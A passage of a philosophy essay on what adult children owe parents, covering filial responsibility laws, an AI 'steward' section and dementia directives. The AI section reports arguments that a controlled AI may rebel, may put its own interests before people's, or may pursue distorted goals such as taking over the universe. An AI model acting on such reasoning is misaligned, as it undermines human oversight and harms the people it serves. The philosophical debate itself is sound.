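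Welch's condition about ability is stricter than Keller's. Under it, the artist has to take a better-paid job if he can and if it would pay for his mother's care, so long as the other conditions hold. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy anticipates two objections. At twenty, Ingrid can't know whether Tomas will need a nursing home when she is forty or die in his garden at ninety, so she can't know what to prepare for. She could also always prepare more, for example by not having children, which would leave more time and money for her father.

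Welch replies that nobody has to give up their serious interests, but this requires a way to decide which interests are serious. If a love of travel counts, adult children can avoid their duties by travelling. If it doesn't, Welch needs to explain why raising children is different. Her condition is easier to accept for modest changes at the time of need, such as swapping shifts or clearing out a spare room, than for the choice of a career twenty years earlier.

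The combined theory explains well what is wrong when a son leaves his father's care to his own wife. The son owes his father gratitude, and his wife can't discharge that duty for him. The same is true of brothers who leave everything to a sister. On a view that counts only whether the parent's needs are met, neither arrangement is wrong if the parent is well looked after.

### A parent who has done grave wrong

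In the film *Music Box* (1989), a Chicago lawyer defends her father, a Hungarian immigrant accused of wartime atrocities. After the case against him collapses, she finds photographs that prove his guilt and sends them to the prosecutor. In a later chapter also titled *Filial duties*, Jeske (2019) applies the gratitude, friendship and special goods accounts to this father and daughter. She concludes that whether a child has filial duties, and how extensive they are, depends on the details of the relationship.

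None of the three accounts obviously releases the daughter from her duty to her father. He was good to her, and gratitude is a response to how he treated her, not how he treated others. They were close, although she might fairly say that she didn't know what he was really like. He also needs someone to stand by him when nobody else will, which is a very clear example of a special good.

She may still have been right to send the photographs. As Jeske points out, filial duties can conflict with more general moral duties, and the daughter also has duties to the people her father harmed and to their families. Those duties can outweigh her duty to protect him, even if that duty is real. She might even owe him visits in prison, although she helped put him there.

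### The five accounts compared

The table assumes that the child can afford to help and that all four parents raised her lovingly. The poor parent, the parent with dementia and the estranged parent all need care that nobody else will pay for. The estranged parent cut the child off years ago for no good reason.

| Account | Loving and poor | Loving and rich | Estranged | With dementia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
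| Debt | Repay the cost of the upbringing, even if the care costs more or less than that | Repay the same sum, though the parent won't miss it | Repay the same sum | Repay the same sum, then stop |
| Gratitude | Show gratitude, but it is unclear whether this means paying for care | Show gratitude, perhaps with visits and calls | Some gratitude for past kindness may remain, if showing it is compatible with mutual respect | Show gratitude, even if the parent can't understand it |
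| Friendship | Help as a loving friend with the same means would | Keep in touch, but no need to send money | Nothing on English's version; on Dixon's, perhaps a little | Doubtful on English's version once the friendship can't continue; on Dixon's, help because of the past friendship |
| Special goods | Pay for the care and give the company that only a child can | Give the company, since the parent can buy the care | Little or nothing, because the parent made no reasonable effort | Provide the care, unless the parent has to keep giving something back |
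| Gratitude for special goods | Provide the care, changing jobs if necessary, within limits | Give the company, out of gratitude | Little or nothing unless mutual respect returns | Provide the care, out of gratitude for what the parent once gave |

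## Laws that compel adult children to support their parents

A judge can order Ingrid to pay for Tomas's care without deciding which of these accounts is right. In several countries, statutes called filial responsibility laws allow a parent who can't afford living expenses, or someone with an interest in the parent's care, to sue an adult child for money.

American laws requiring adults to support their parents go back to the Elizabethan Poor Law of 1601, which required English families to support relatives who couldn't support themselves. According to IBTimes UK's *Filial Support Law Ruling* (2026), more than forty states once had such laws. States began repealing them in the 1960s, after the introduction of Medicaid, the public programme that pays for the care of people with little money. Utah repealed its law as recently as 2024. Counts of the states that still had one in 2026 range from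 26 to 29.

### Who can sue, and what they have to show

The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Relatives' liability; procedure* requires the spouse, children and parents of an "indigent" person to care for that person or help financially. The indigent person can sue them, as can any other person or public body with an interest in his or her care. A nursing home with an unpaid bill can therefore sue a resident's child, even if the child never signed anything.

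The claimant has to show that the parent can't pay and that the child can. The court then sets the amount. If a child intentionally ignores the order, the court can send him to jail for up to six months.

Pennsylvania's courts read "indigent" broadly to include parents who aren't destitute but don't have the means to pay for their own care. Nursing homes are expensive enough that this could include many people who have never thought of themselves as poor.

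The statute has no general formula for a child's ability to pay, so a lot depends on which expenses the judge believes. In an older Pennsylvania case, *Commonwealth ex rel. Home for the Jewish Aged v. Kotzker*, a son with only himself and his wife to support testified that his monthly expenses used up all his pay. The appeals court thought he had inflated his spending on food, house repairs, toiletries and clothing, and upheld an order to pay $10 a week toward his parents' support.

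### John Pittas and his mother's bill

John Pittas's mother moved into a Pennsylvania nursing home run by the Health Care and Retirement Corporation of America (HCR) in September 2007, after rehabilitation for injuries from a car accident. She left in March 2008 and moved to Greece with a large part of her bill unpaid, and HCR sued her son in May.

Three arbitrators found for Pittas. HCR took the case to a trial court, which ordered him to pay $92,943.41. The state's Superior Court upheld that order in 2012. Judge Olson addressed three arguments from Pittas in *Health Care & Retirement Corporation of America v. John Pittas* (2012).

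Pittas argued that HCR had to prove he could pay, and that the trial judge had wrongly made him prove he couldn't. Olson agreed with him, and by then so did HCR, but the result was the same. HCR had produced four years of Pittas's tax returns and his bank statements. Pittas had also testified that his net income was over $85,000 and that he had recently paid off a tax debt at $1,100 a month. He said his other bills left him unable to help, but he offered no proof of them and the trial judge didn't believe him.

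Pittas also argued that nobody had shown that his mother was indigent. HCR's evidence was a bank statement and her admission sheet, which indicated that she received about $1,000 a month from Social Security and a share of her husband's veteran's benefit. Olson thought this was enough because Pittas had given no sign that she had anything else.

Pittas also argued, as most people probably would, that he shouldn't have to pay before his mother's husband, her two other grown children, or Medicaid. Her Medicaid application was still under appeal. Olson replied that the statute doesn't require a claimant to look to other sources first or wait for Medicaid, and that Pittas could have brought the other relatives into the case to share the burden but hadn't. So a nursing home can sue whichever relative looks able to pay and leave that relative to pursue the rest of the family.

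The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania (2013) refused to hear a further appeal. The liability rules are still in force, and their wording is unchanged in Counsel Stack's *Pennsylvania Statutes* for 2026.

Olson's reading of the statute is hard to fault, but the result divides the family's duties poorly. If the mother raised all three children alike, the other two also owed her something under any of the accounts of filial obligation. The sum doesn't fit the debt account either, because the court based the amount on the nursing home's charges rather than on what she had spent raising her son.

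### Parents who left or abused their children

A child in Pennsylvania does not have to support a parent who abandoned her for ten years while she was a minor. Kreisher, a Pennsylvania judge, quoted the same rule from the state's support law as amended in 1955. The defence is narrow. If a father leaves when his daughter is nine, she comes of age before the ten years are up and may have to pay for his nursing home. The defence, as worded, also does not cover a daughter whose father stayed and beat her.

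Singapore's law gives a tribunal much more discretion. Parliament passed it in 1995, with 50 members voting for it at the second reading and 13 voting against or abstaining, according to the National Library Board's *Maintenance of Parents Act*. Under Singapore Statutes Online's *Maintenance of Parents Act 1995*, a resident aged 60 or over who can't afford basic needs such as food, shelter and medical care can claim an allowance from children aged 21 or over. A child has to pay only if she can still meet her own needs and those of her spouse and children. The tribunal can also consider how the parent used up his savings and can divide the payments among several children.

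Even then, the tribunal can make an order only if it thinks this would be "just and equitable". If the child proves that the parent abandoned, abused or neglected her, the tribunal can dismiss the claim or reduce the payments.

To prove it, though, she had to face the parent again. REACH's *Public Consultation on the Amendments to the Maintenance of Parents Act*, a government paper from before the latest changes, reported that about a third of the tribunal's cases involved such allegations. The tribunal dismissed most of the claims in which it found severe abuse, but some children gave in before it could hear their cases. A woman REACH calls Betty had left home at seventeen because her mother and her mother's partner abused her. When her mother claimed maintenance about twenty years later, Betty wrote that the process had brought her close to a breakdown, and she agreed during mediation to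 pay every month.

Since 1 July 2024, a parent with a record of abusing, neglecting or abandoning the child has needed the tribunal's permission to claim, according to the Ministry of Social and Family Development's *About Maintenance of Parents Act*. The parent must show a good arguable case that the abuse didn't happen, or that the child should pay anyway. The tribunal usually decides this without telling the child. This rule would probably have protected Betty if there was an official record of what happened to her. But plenty of abuse leaves no record, and a child without one may still have to describe the abuse to officials herself.

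These defences make the duty depend on how the parent behaved when the child was young. That fits the gratitude account much better than the debt account, on which a cruel father who paid for everything could still claim support. Neither law requires the parent to be giving anything back now, so the philosophers' dispute about reciprocity doesn't arise. The defences fit less well with public opinion in Singapore. In *Speech by Mr Eric Chua, Senior Parliamentary Secretary*, Chua supported the bill that protects children from some bad parents, but he also cited a 2019 government survey in which 96% of people aged 15 to 64 agreed that they had a duty to look after their parents "regardless of their qualities and faults".

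### Germany's €100,000 limit

In Germany, the civil code requires parents and children to support each other, but parents hardly ever sue their children for support. If a parent's pension, savings and care insurance don't cover a nursing home, the welfare office pays the rest and may then claim support from the child in the parent's place.

Since January 2020, the German welfare office has been able to claim maintenance from a child only if the child's income is above €100,000 a year, according to the provision quoted in Haufe's *Hintergründe und Grundlagen des Elternunterhaltes*. Pflegestützpunkte Berlin's advice leaflet, *Unterhaltspflicht von Kindern für pflegebedürftige Eltern (Hilfe zur Pflege)* (2025), adds that a spouse's income doesn't count and that the office doesn't routinely check children's incomes. According to *Pflegeheim*, an article on a German benefits-advice site, the office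 can also reclaim gifts a parent made in the last ten years, whatever the child earns, so a son on a small salary might pay no maintenance but still have to hand back a house.

Above the limit, the child's contribution is based on her net income after deductions such as support for her own children and pension savings. She keeps the first €2,650 a month and 70% of anything over that, according to *Pflege und Elternunterhalt* (2026). If she has €4,000 a month left after deductions, she would normally pay at most 30% of the remaining €1,350, or €405.

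A daughter earning €99,000 owes the welfare office nothing, while one earning €101,000 may owe it several hundred euros a month. In a case that reached the Federal Court of Justice in October 2024 (Omnilex, 2024), a lower court had tried to remove this inconsistency by protecting an amount well above the child's income. The Federal Court instead accepted €2,650 as a minimum, according to *Pflegegeld*.

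The limit may not last. In June 2026 the health ministry announced in a draft care reform that the government would reverse the 2020 relief in a separate law. ntv's *Warken pocht auf Zahlung von Kindern für Pflegekosten der Eltern* (2026) reported that the health minister, Nina Warken, stood by the plan despite fierce criticism. Katrin Staffler, the government's own commissioner for care, said it would be wrong to abolish the limit completely. On 25 June the German parliament closed a petition to raise the limit with inflation, without granting it (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026). On 1 August the €100,000 limit still applied, and there was no bill to replace it.

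### Does the parent get more?

The German plan is meant to relieve the municipalities, which pay for care when parents can't. *Elternunterhalt für das Pflegeheim* points out that requiring more children to pay wouldn't make a nursing home place cheaper or increase what the insurance pays. It would move part of the cost from public budgets to families without changing the parent's care.

That seems right about who pays, but the amounts are less clear. Municipal spending on care rose markedly after 2020, but we can't tell from the rise alone how much of it the limit caused. Seven municipalities are reportedly challenging the limit in the constitutional court.

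The payment in the Pittas case also substituted for public money. His mother had already received her care and left the country, so the $92,943.41 was for the nursing home. Pittas accepted that if she won her Medicaid appeal, the Medicaid money would go towards clearing his liability.

Liability could even leave a parent with less care, for example if a father refuses a nursing home to spare his daughter the bill. When Germany introduced the limit, the labour ministry argued that overstretched relatives should be able to arrange professional care without fearing the cost to the whole family, and that parents should not have to worry about burdening their children. There seems to be no good study of how often parents refuse care for this reason.

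Forcing children to pay is more likely to help parents who would otherwise get little from the state. An old man living alone in Singapore on too little money may eat better if his son has to send him an allowance. But when a parent lives in a state-funded welfare home, the child's payment would presumably save the government money. Chua denied that the 2023 amendments were meant to shift the burden to children, and said that officials would step in only as a last resort.

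The direct effects are small because few people use these laws. According to CBS News' *Can a nursing home pursue family members for unpaid bills?*, American states rarely enforce theirs, particularly when Medicaid is involved. In Singapore, just over 100 parents sought an order in 2022. More than 80% of the cases handled by the country's commissioner end in conciliation, according to the Ministry of Social and Family Development's *Conciliation process*. Some children may pay because they know a parent could sue, and counts of claims would not include them. A high settlement rate also doesn't show that the settlements were fair, since Betty's case ended in an agreement too.

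### Visits and affection

China has tried to compel contact as well as financial support. A law in force since July 2013 requires family members who live apart from an elderly relative to visit or send greetings regularly. Moise (2026), in *Țările în care copiii pot ajunge în instanță dacă își ignoră părinții*, notes that the law sets no number of visits, although neglected parents can in some situations go to mediation or court. Moise also describes India's 2007 law as a way for parents to claim maintenance through a special tribunal.

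A judge could order Ingrid to visit Tomas every second Sunday and could find out whether she went, but couldn't make her listen to him or be pleased to see him. If Tomas knew the court had ordered her visit, it might be worth less to him than a neighbour's.

Seah Kian Peng, the member of parliament behind the 2023 amendments to Singapore's parental support law, said that the law does not seek to enforce filial piety, theAsianparent reported. The tribunal can now give directions about things other than money, such as a child's access to the parent. It can also make payments conditional on steps such as the parent attending counselling for gambling. One mother with gambling debts, whose claim the tribunal had dismissed before it had this power, stopped going to counselling after one session.

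A parent who sues a child for money can also lose the child's affection, which no court can order. REACH describes a Mr Tan, who lived in a welfare home while his son held a management job, collected rent on a flat and refused to help. Mr Tan wouldn't file a claim because he feared damaging his relationship with this son and losing the chance to see his other children. The government considered letting an official claim on behalf of such parents without their consent. After a third of the people it surveyed said the parent's wishes should be respected, it proposed instead that the official could find the children and make them attend conciliation. This might bring Mr Tan and his son together, but only to discuss money.

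## Whether an AI could owe humanity what a child owes a parent

Nobody could take an AI steward to a tribunal to claim maintenance, and a steward more powerful than humanity could ignore the tribunal's order anyway. It would look after people only if it wanted to or recognised a duty to, so it matters whether it would have such a duty.

Suppose a company spends $3 billion training an AI and rents it out to businesses. Over thirty years the company improves the AI until it runs the power stations, hospitals and food supply of every country, and people no longer know how to run them without it. Does the AI owe people what Ingrid owes Tomas?

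### If nothing is good or bad for the AI

Ingrid can owe Tomas gratitude for her milk because the milk did her good, but it isn't clear that anything could do an AI good. The philosophers Schwitzgebel and Sebo (2025) write that AI systems with sentience, agency and moral status might arrive soon or never. If the steward has none of these, even a new data centre would do it no good. It would then have nothing to be grateful for and no friends, and nobody could have given it special goods.

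The plain debt account doesn't obviously fail here, because it counts only what the parents spent. A shipping firm can owe a bank money without having feelings, but its directors understand the loan and can repay it. The steward would also need to be able to understand and repay its debt, which is different from being able to benefit. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (Mossakowski and Grass, 2026) defines a "subject" as something with agency, awareness of itself and of other minds, independent thought and norms, a continuous identity, and direct knowledge of its own mental states. It leaves sentience aside for lack of space. An AI might meet most of this definition, and so be able to have duties, without anything being good or bad for it.

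If an AI steward can't act on moral reasons at all, it owes nobody anything. The duties belong to the people who run it, just as the duty to keep a patient breathing belongs to the nurse and not the ventilator. But suppose the steward can act on moral reasons and can also benefit from what others do for it.

### What the makers gave up, and for whom

If what a child owes a parent is simply a debt, the steward owes the company $3 billion, whatever the company's motives. The steward has probably earned the company several times that in fees, so it would have repaid the debt long before anyone needed care.

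The company also isn't humanity, and most people gave up nothing to make the AI. A man who posted a soup recipe online may have helped to train it, but he lost nothing by doing so. A translator who lost her job to the AI didn't give it up to make the AI, and if anyone should compensate her, it is probably the company.

An AI steward may not owe its makers for its existence. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) imagine a robot with human-like intelligence and feelings that costs $1,000 to build and $10 a month to maintain. Its owner decides to spend the $10 on a magazine subscription instead. When the robot objects, he calls it an ingrate that owes him its life. Schwitzgebel and Garza compare the owner to a couple who painlessly kill their son on his ninth birthday because they would rather buy a boat. The boy had eight happy years he wouldn't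 otherwise have had, but his existence is "not a callable debt".

This argument is about whether the owner may switch the robot off. Someone could accept it and still think the robot owes the owner something milder, such as help in his old age. But they would need a reason for this, and the mere fact that the owner made the robot no longer looks like a good one.

Gratitude depends on why the makers acted. Hunt (2023), in *Person-Creating and Filial Piety*, describes a salesman who gives a baby a bottle to demonstrate his brand of formula. He isn't acting as a parent, because his goal is to sell formula and a parent's goal is to create a person. Hunt separates the goal of an action from the motive for it. A mechanic who fixes cars only for the pay is still fixing cars. So a company that set out to create a flourishing person because it expected such an AI to sell well would be a bad parent,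 but still a parent. One that set out to make a product would be more like the salesman. Hunt also thinks that parents shouldn't set out to make a helper for their old age, which is close to what an AI steward would be made to be.

Pruss (2026) is stricter, arguing that making a person to serve our purposes treats that person as a mere means, even if our purpose is that the AI should live its own free life. Unless having a baby is very different from making an artefact, his argument seems too strong, since it would also condemn a couple who have a baby because they want her to live freely.

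Some of the company's engineers may have cared about the AI. *Filial duties towards non-custodial parents*, an article about parents who lost custody of their children, bases gratitude on special sacrifices that a parent made for the child's well-being, even if the parent had other motives too. The parent may have had a duty to make the sacrifice, but it has to be a burden, because otherwise we would owe gratitude to every driver who avoided hitting us. A company that merely refrained from pointless cruelty would therefore not deserve the AI's thanks, but an engineer who risked her job to stop a training method that seemed to hurt the AI probably would.

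Even then, the steward would owe gratitude to the engineer and not to eight billion other people, just as Ingrid's gratitude to Tomas doesn't extend to everyone in his town. Humanity would have a better claim if it had acted together. As Schwitzgebel and Garza point out, a society could pass regulations to ensure that its AIs flourish. If those regulations required sacrifices and people accepted them for the AIs' sake, that would be much more like what Tomas did.

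### Whether making someone is enough

Philosophers disagree about whether a biological tie matters by itself. According to *Filial duties towards non-custodial parents*, a growing number think it matters little or not at all. Some compare special concern for people just because they are biological relatives to special concern for people of one's own race. On their view, a woman whose parents gave her up for adoption at birth owes them very little, if anything.

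Hunt takes the biological tie far more seriously. He thinks a child could not have existed with different biological parents, so being their child is part of who she is. But even he leans towards the view that people who only procreate are owed little or no filial piety, because they stop taking part in creating the person. Against this, he notes that sperm and egg donors often want to know that their offspring will go to a good home, and that donor-conceived children aren't indifferent to their donors. These feelings are real, but being curious about a donor doesn't amount to owing the donor care in old age.

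The company does more than a donor, because it spends months or years shaping the AI's values. Still, Hunt says nobody can be a parent for hire. A daycare worker may feed and comfort a child all day, but she is free to quit, and so are the people who train an AI.

### Affection and special goods

On English's friendship account, the steward's duties would come from affection. Jeske bases the main filial duties on intimacy, and counts two people as intimate only if they like or love each other, know each other better than strangers do, want to spend time together, and care about each other more than they care about just anyone. A steward could perhaps have this kind of relationship with a retired teacher who talks to it every evening, but hardly with everybody, since it would have to care about each person more than about people in general.

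An AI's affection for its teacher might not be free either. Kupfer worried that Tomas had too much influence over Ingrid's values, but Tomas could not directly set how fond she was of him. Schwitzgebel and Garza think we might have almost godlike control over an AI's psychology, including its default level of happiness.

Mossakowski and Grass want makers to give up much of this control. They propose "autonomy-supporting parenting", in which people guide an AI firmly at first and then gradually hand over decisions, starting in limited areas. People would also negotiate the AI's goals with it and discuss changes instead of announcing a shutdown. Mossakowski and Grass admit this carries considerable risks, but think permanent control is riskier because it will probably provoke a rebellion. If they are right, an AI raised this way might have real friends, but it might also drift away from them,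 and on English's account its duties would then end.

Mossakowski and Grass also ask what people could give an AI that it couldn't produce for itself, and suggest surprise, creativity, empathy and meaning. They present these as incentives to cooperate rather than as grounds for a duty, but the same things could also be special goods. Anything on the list stops being special, though, once an AI can produce it for itself. Legal standing in human society is a better candidate, because only people could have given it to the AI while they were still in charge.

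The steward's services are less special. Tomas wants Ingrid in particular at Christmas, but few people care who supplies their electricity. If three companies' AIs could run the power stations equally well, people could get the same service from any of them. If only one could, it would be hard to replace, like the only pharmacist in a remote town, but that wouldn't make its relationship with people like a daughter's with her parent.

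### Why an AI might not care about its makers

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, think it quite unlikely that an AI would treat us as parents. In *Will AI treat us as its "parents"?*, from the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that almost all mammals and birds care for their young, but only a few species care for their parents. Even among primates this isn't universal. They trace the human habit to conditions such as long childhoods, life in large groups, and old people who could pass on knowledge and help to raise children. Under these conditions, people who looked after their parents indirectly helped their own siblings and children, so the habit spread. These conditions are unlikely to apply to an AI.

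By itself, the evidence from animals is fairly weak, because nobody was trying to breed sheep that look after their mothers, whereas a company can train an AI to look after people. But Yudkowsky and Soares reply that natural selection "trained" humans for reproductive fitness, and humans ended up caring about things correlated with fitness and hardly at all about fitness itself. An AI trained to love its parents would, at best, probably care about something correlated with filial care. It might keep people alive against their will, or stop them having children and leave the last generation modestly comfortable while it takes the rest of the universe.

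Human carers sometimes do a mild version of this. Ingrid might keep Tomas on a ventilator because she can't bear to lose him, but a doctor or a judge could stop her.

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* takes concerns about alien motivations seriously but considers them less worrying than Yudkowsky and Soares do. It argues that developers don't need to build AIs with long-term goals that we would be happy to see pursued extremely hard. But the essay is mainly about AIs of intermediate ability, so its argument is less reassuring about an AI powerful enough to be humanity's steward.

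Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is about what an AI would want, but a son who feels nothing for his mother may still owe her care. Their argument would count against the duty itself only if the AI couldn't respond to moral reasons at all. Still, if they are right about motivation, proving to an AI steward that it has a duty might not help us.

### What the makers owe

Schwitzgebel and Garza open their 2015 paper with a speech from Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, in which the monster offers to be mild and docile if his maker will do what he owes him. They argue that people who create an AI with human-like reasoning and feelings owe it more than they owe a human stranger. In their view, the makers must support it, or at least give it a fair chance of a satisfactory life, and shouldn't choose features that doom it to pointless misery.

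They consider three models for this duty. An employer's duties are probably too weak, unless the AI can already support itself and takes the job willingly. A parent's duties fit better if the AI couldn't survive without its makers and they shape its character as it grows. A god's duties may fit best if someone controls both its character and its world. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel (2024), in *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be*, add a pet owner's duties as a model for artificial life in general.

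Makers who ignore these duties will find it hard to claim anything from the AI later. On Welch's theory, for instance, they would probably have lost the mutual respect that gratitude requires. Schwitzgebel (2023) goes further, arguing that AI "children" would deserve the freedom to develop values that differ from ours. He thinks that if this freedom is too dangerous, we shouldn't make them.

### An AI that wants to serve

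A company might try to avoid this problem by building an AI that wants nothing more than to look after people. That desire wouldn't fully replace a duty. At four in the morning, Tomas hardly minds whether the nurse comes out of duty or because she loves her job, but her duty also includes leaving him alone when he has refused help. If the AI's desire is slightly wrong, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, it would need some other reason to stop when people refuse its help.

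Building such an AI might also wrong it. Steve Petersen has defended willing AI servants, provided they enjoy their work and would still choose it after reflecting well. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020) disagree in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*. They imagine a robot butler, Robo-Jeeves, that would gladly burn off its legs to make its owner smile. They think such a being lacks self-respect, because it can't see that it matters as much as its owner does. It also can't think independently about what to value, so if its owner irrationally prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, it must too.

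Schwitzgebel and Garza find another case harder. Sun Probe is a conscious spacecraft whose first act is to set off joyfully on a suicidal scientific mission into the Sun. Second Probe grows up with robot parents, goes to school, becomes a solar scientist and then makes the same choice. The two probes may be identical except for their memories, but Schwitzgebel and Garza think Second Probe chose more freely because it had time to consider other values. They conclude that an AI with a human-like ability to reflect should get that time too.

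A devoted steward seems closer to Sun Probe than to Robo-Jeeves, because keeping eight billion people alive is worthwhile and the steward could do it without thinking itself less important than them. Evolution gave Tomas much of his love for the baby Ingrid, but his case differs from the steward's. Evolution isn't an agent, so it couldn't have wronged him, and he had decades to develop other interests before she was born.

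*Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)* (Schwitzgebel, 2025) argues that an AI person with proper self-respect could never be completely safe, because it would sometimes put its own interests before ours. Schwitzgebel expects classical utilitarians to disagree, since a world full of delighted servants contains a lot of pleasure. He also allows an exception if one safe and aligned superintelligence were the only way to save humanity. A company building a steward would probably claim this exception. Even if the claim were true, it would only excuse the company, and the steward wouldn't owe anyone gratitude for being made servile in an emergency.

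The filial account most likely to apply is therefore gratitude for special goods. For it to apply, people in general, not just one company, would have to treat the AI well for its own sake while it was still weak, make some sacrifices to do so, and give it things it could get from nobody else. They would also have to leave it free to form its own values, and it might then conclude that it owes them less than they had hoped. Mossakowski and Grass see a first step in the attention to AI welfare at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, but this is still one company's policy towards its own product.

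### Need and power without kinship

An AI steward might have a duty to help humanity without being its child. Anyone who can easily save a toddler drowning in a pond has to do it, whoever the parents are. If the steward could keep hospitals running with little sacrifice, it would have a similar duty. Welch objects that this is only charity. That matters if we want to know what daughters owe their parents, but charity would be enough for the patients in the steward's hospitals.

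However, a duty to rescue ends when the toddler is safely on the bank, and it doesn't entitle the rescuer to make decisions for her family. It also gives the steward no special reason to help humans, so the steward might decide that animals or other AIs need its help more.

Taking control of people's lives creates a stronger duty. Suppose a driver picks up an injured hiker from a busy path and takes her far into the desert. He now owes her much more than the other passers-by do, because she can no longer turn to them for help. Schwitzgebel and Garza make a similar point about humans in charge of AIs. They think people who adopt an AI from a previous caretaker take on burdens like those of its maker, and that someone with godlike power over simulated beings probably has to ensure they don't suffer needlessly. The same should be true of an AI in charge of humans. If the steward took over the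 power stations and people forgot how to run them, it would owe them electricity, even if its makers had treated it badly.

Unlike Ingrid, who will always be Tomas's daughter, a steward could complete this duty by teaching people to run the power stations again and returning control to them. It would also owe less if it never chose to take charge. If the company built it for the job and gave it no way to refuse, much of the responsibility would stay with the company.

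## Past wishes and present contentment in dementia

Ingrid may be sure she owes Tomas care and still not know what to do when he falls ill. Under the orthodox order of standards, she looks first to his advance directive, even if he wrote it before he found out how much he likes his chair by the window. Philosophers have mostly debated this problem using the case of a woman called Margo.

### A happy woman with Alzheimer's disease

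Andrew Firlik met Margo, who had Alzheimer's disease, while he was at medical school, and wrote about her in 1991. She painted the same picture every day, read her mystery novel in seemingly random order, and didn't seem to remember anybody's name. Firlik hadn't expected anyone to enjoy a life like this, but he described Margo as "undeniably one of the happiest people" he had ever known (quoted in Carter 2022, *Advance Directives*).

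In his book *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin added a supposition of his own. Imagine that years earlier, while she was well, Margo had signed a directive refusing lifesaving treatment if she ever developed dementia. Now she catches pneumonia, and a course of antibiotics would probably cure it. (Dale, in *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives*, treats the directive and the pneumonia as events in the real Margo's life, but Dworkin only asked his readers to imagine the directive.)

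Dworkin thought the doctors should follow the directive and let her die. A Dutch doctor went further in 2016 by giving a patient a lethal injection because of an old request.

### Dworkin's argument

Dworkin's reasoning, which Carter and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy both set out at length, goes roughly like this:

1. People have two kinds of interests. Experiential interests are interests in having good experiences and avoiding bad ones, such as enjoying lunch or not being bored. Critical interests are interests in having what one values come true, whether or not one experiences it. A father's interest in his children doing well is a critical interest.
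2. Critical interests matter more, because they give a life its overall shape.
3. The point of autonomy is to let people shape their whole lives by their own values.
4. Someone with serious dementia can no longer think about her life as a whole. Her present choices therefore aren't exercises of autonomy in this sense, and she has no new opinion about her critical interests.
5. She is still the same person, and her critical interests are still hers after she has forgotten them.
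6. Respect for autonomy favours the directive, because it was her last decision about the shape of her life.
7. Beneficence favours the directive too, because the best thing for her is whatever serves her most important interests, and she said what those were when she signed it.

Dworkin thinks that giving Margo the antibiotics would neither respect her nor do her good, so doctors don't have to choose between the two.

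We often reason about the dead in the way the fifth step does, though the step may sound odd. If a sailor loved his wooden boat, Dworkin thinks it makes sense to look after it for his sake after he dies. But it would make no sense to give a woman of eighty a doll for her own sake because she loved dolls at six, since her interest in playing with them was only experiential.

Hershenov (2016) argues that the dignity and interests Dworkin appeals to can't justify ending the lives of dementia patients like Margo, and that Dworkin's idea of dignity wouldn't give us a reason to cure them either. The second claim seems too strong. If Margo once wanted above all to keep her mind, and that interest is still hers, it is an excellent reason to cure her.

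The third step needs more defence, because there is a simpler explanation of why we let people make their own decisions, which is that they usually know better than anyone else what is good for them. Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, calls this the evidentiary view. It would give Margo's directive very little weight, since people are poor judges of how they would fare in a situation they have never been in. But Dworkin points out that we also respect the autonomy of smokers who wish they didn't smoke, and of a patient who gives up treatment so that someone else can have it, though none of them claims to be doing what is best for himself. He prefers what he calls the integrity view, on which we let a man refuse a life-saving amputation because he has a right to live by his own values.

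To show that an earlier decision can take priority over a present wish, Dworkin describes a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood transfusions even if he later begs for one, and who does beg for one after an accident.

If the man begging for a transfusion is in his right mind, Dworkin would give it to him, even if confident that the man would be appalled the next day, because a man in charge of his own life has made a new decision. But if the accident has also temporarily deranged the man, Dworkin thinks that giving him the blood would violate his autonomy. The man begs for the transfusion and would later regret it in both cases, so Dworkin concludes that what matters is whether he had the capacity to cancel his earlier decision.

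The comparison is clever, but it doesn't quite apply to Margo. It shows that later regret isn't enough to justify ignoring a plea, but not that regret is irrelevant, because the deranged man will recover and have to live with what the doctors did. Margo won't recover, so she will never be appalled that someone gave her antibiotics.

Dworkin admits that his conclusion is austere. It would apply even to a patient who pleads to live. He allows that doctors may be unable to refuse such a plea, and may have good reasons to give in, but insists that doing so would violate the patient's autonomy.

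Dworkin's argument from autonomy, though, applies only to patients who actually made a past decision about the situation they are now in. If Margo had merely been the sort of person who would have hated dementia, her family could use this as evidence about her best interests, but they couldn't claim to be respecting her autonomy. Dworkin thinks most people with dementia have never made such a decision.

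### The patient in the room

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser objects that a surrogate's decisions can affect only the present and the future. It may be a pity that Margo didn't get the ending she wanted, but the doctors have to decide what to do for the woman in front of them. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), she argues that doctors should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives.

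Dworkin can reply that people often satisfy interests long after those interests were formed. If a woman wanted her letters burned, her son can still burn them after she has forgotten writing them, and it would be strange to tell him that he can no longer fulfill her wish.

This is a good answer to the claim that past interests are beyond help, but it doesn't show that dying would be good for Margo. Byers (2020), in *Eudaimonia and well-being*, explains Jennifer Hawkins's proposal that something is good for a person only if, at the time, it improves her experience or she values it. Margo's death would meet neither condition. In *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia*, Hawkins rejects three ways of using a patient's past desires to show that death would be best for her, including the appeal to the shape of her whole life. If Hawkins is right, looking after the sailor's boat does the dead sailor no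 good either, which many people could probably accept. Hawkins's argument counts against Dworkin's seventh step but not his sixth, since people can have a right to make choices that are bad for them.

Dresser also argues that people are bad at predicting what dementia will be like. When Margo signed her directive, she couldn't have known how life with dementia would feel to her or what therapies would be available. Dale replies that people constantly make decisions without knowing how things will turn out. Margo may well have known that some people with dementia are happy and refused treatment anyway.

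Who is right seems to depend on why Margo signed the directive. If she refused treatment because she expected to be frightened and miserable, she was mistaken about the facts, and it is hard to see why she should die for that. If she thought it would be degrading to end up painting the same picture every day, however cheerfully, her cheerfulness now doesn't show that she was wrong.

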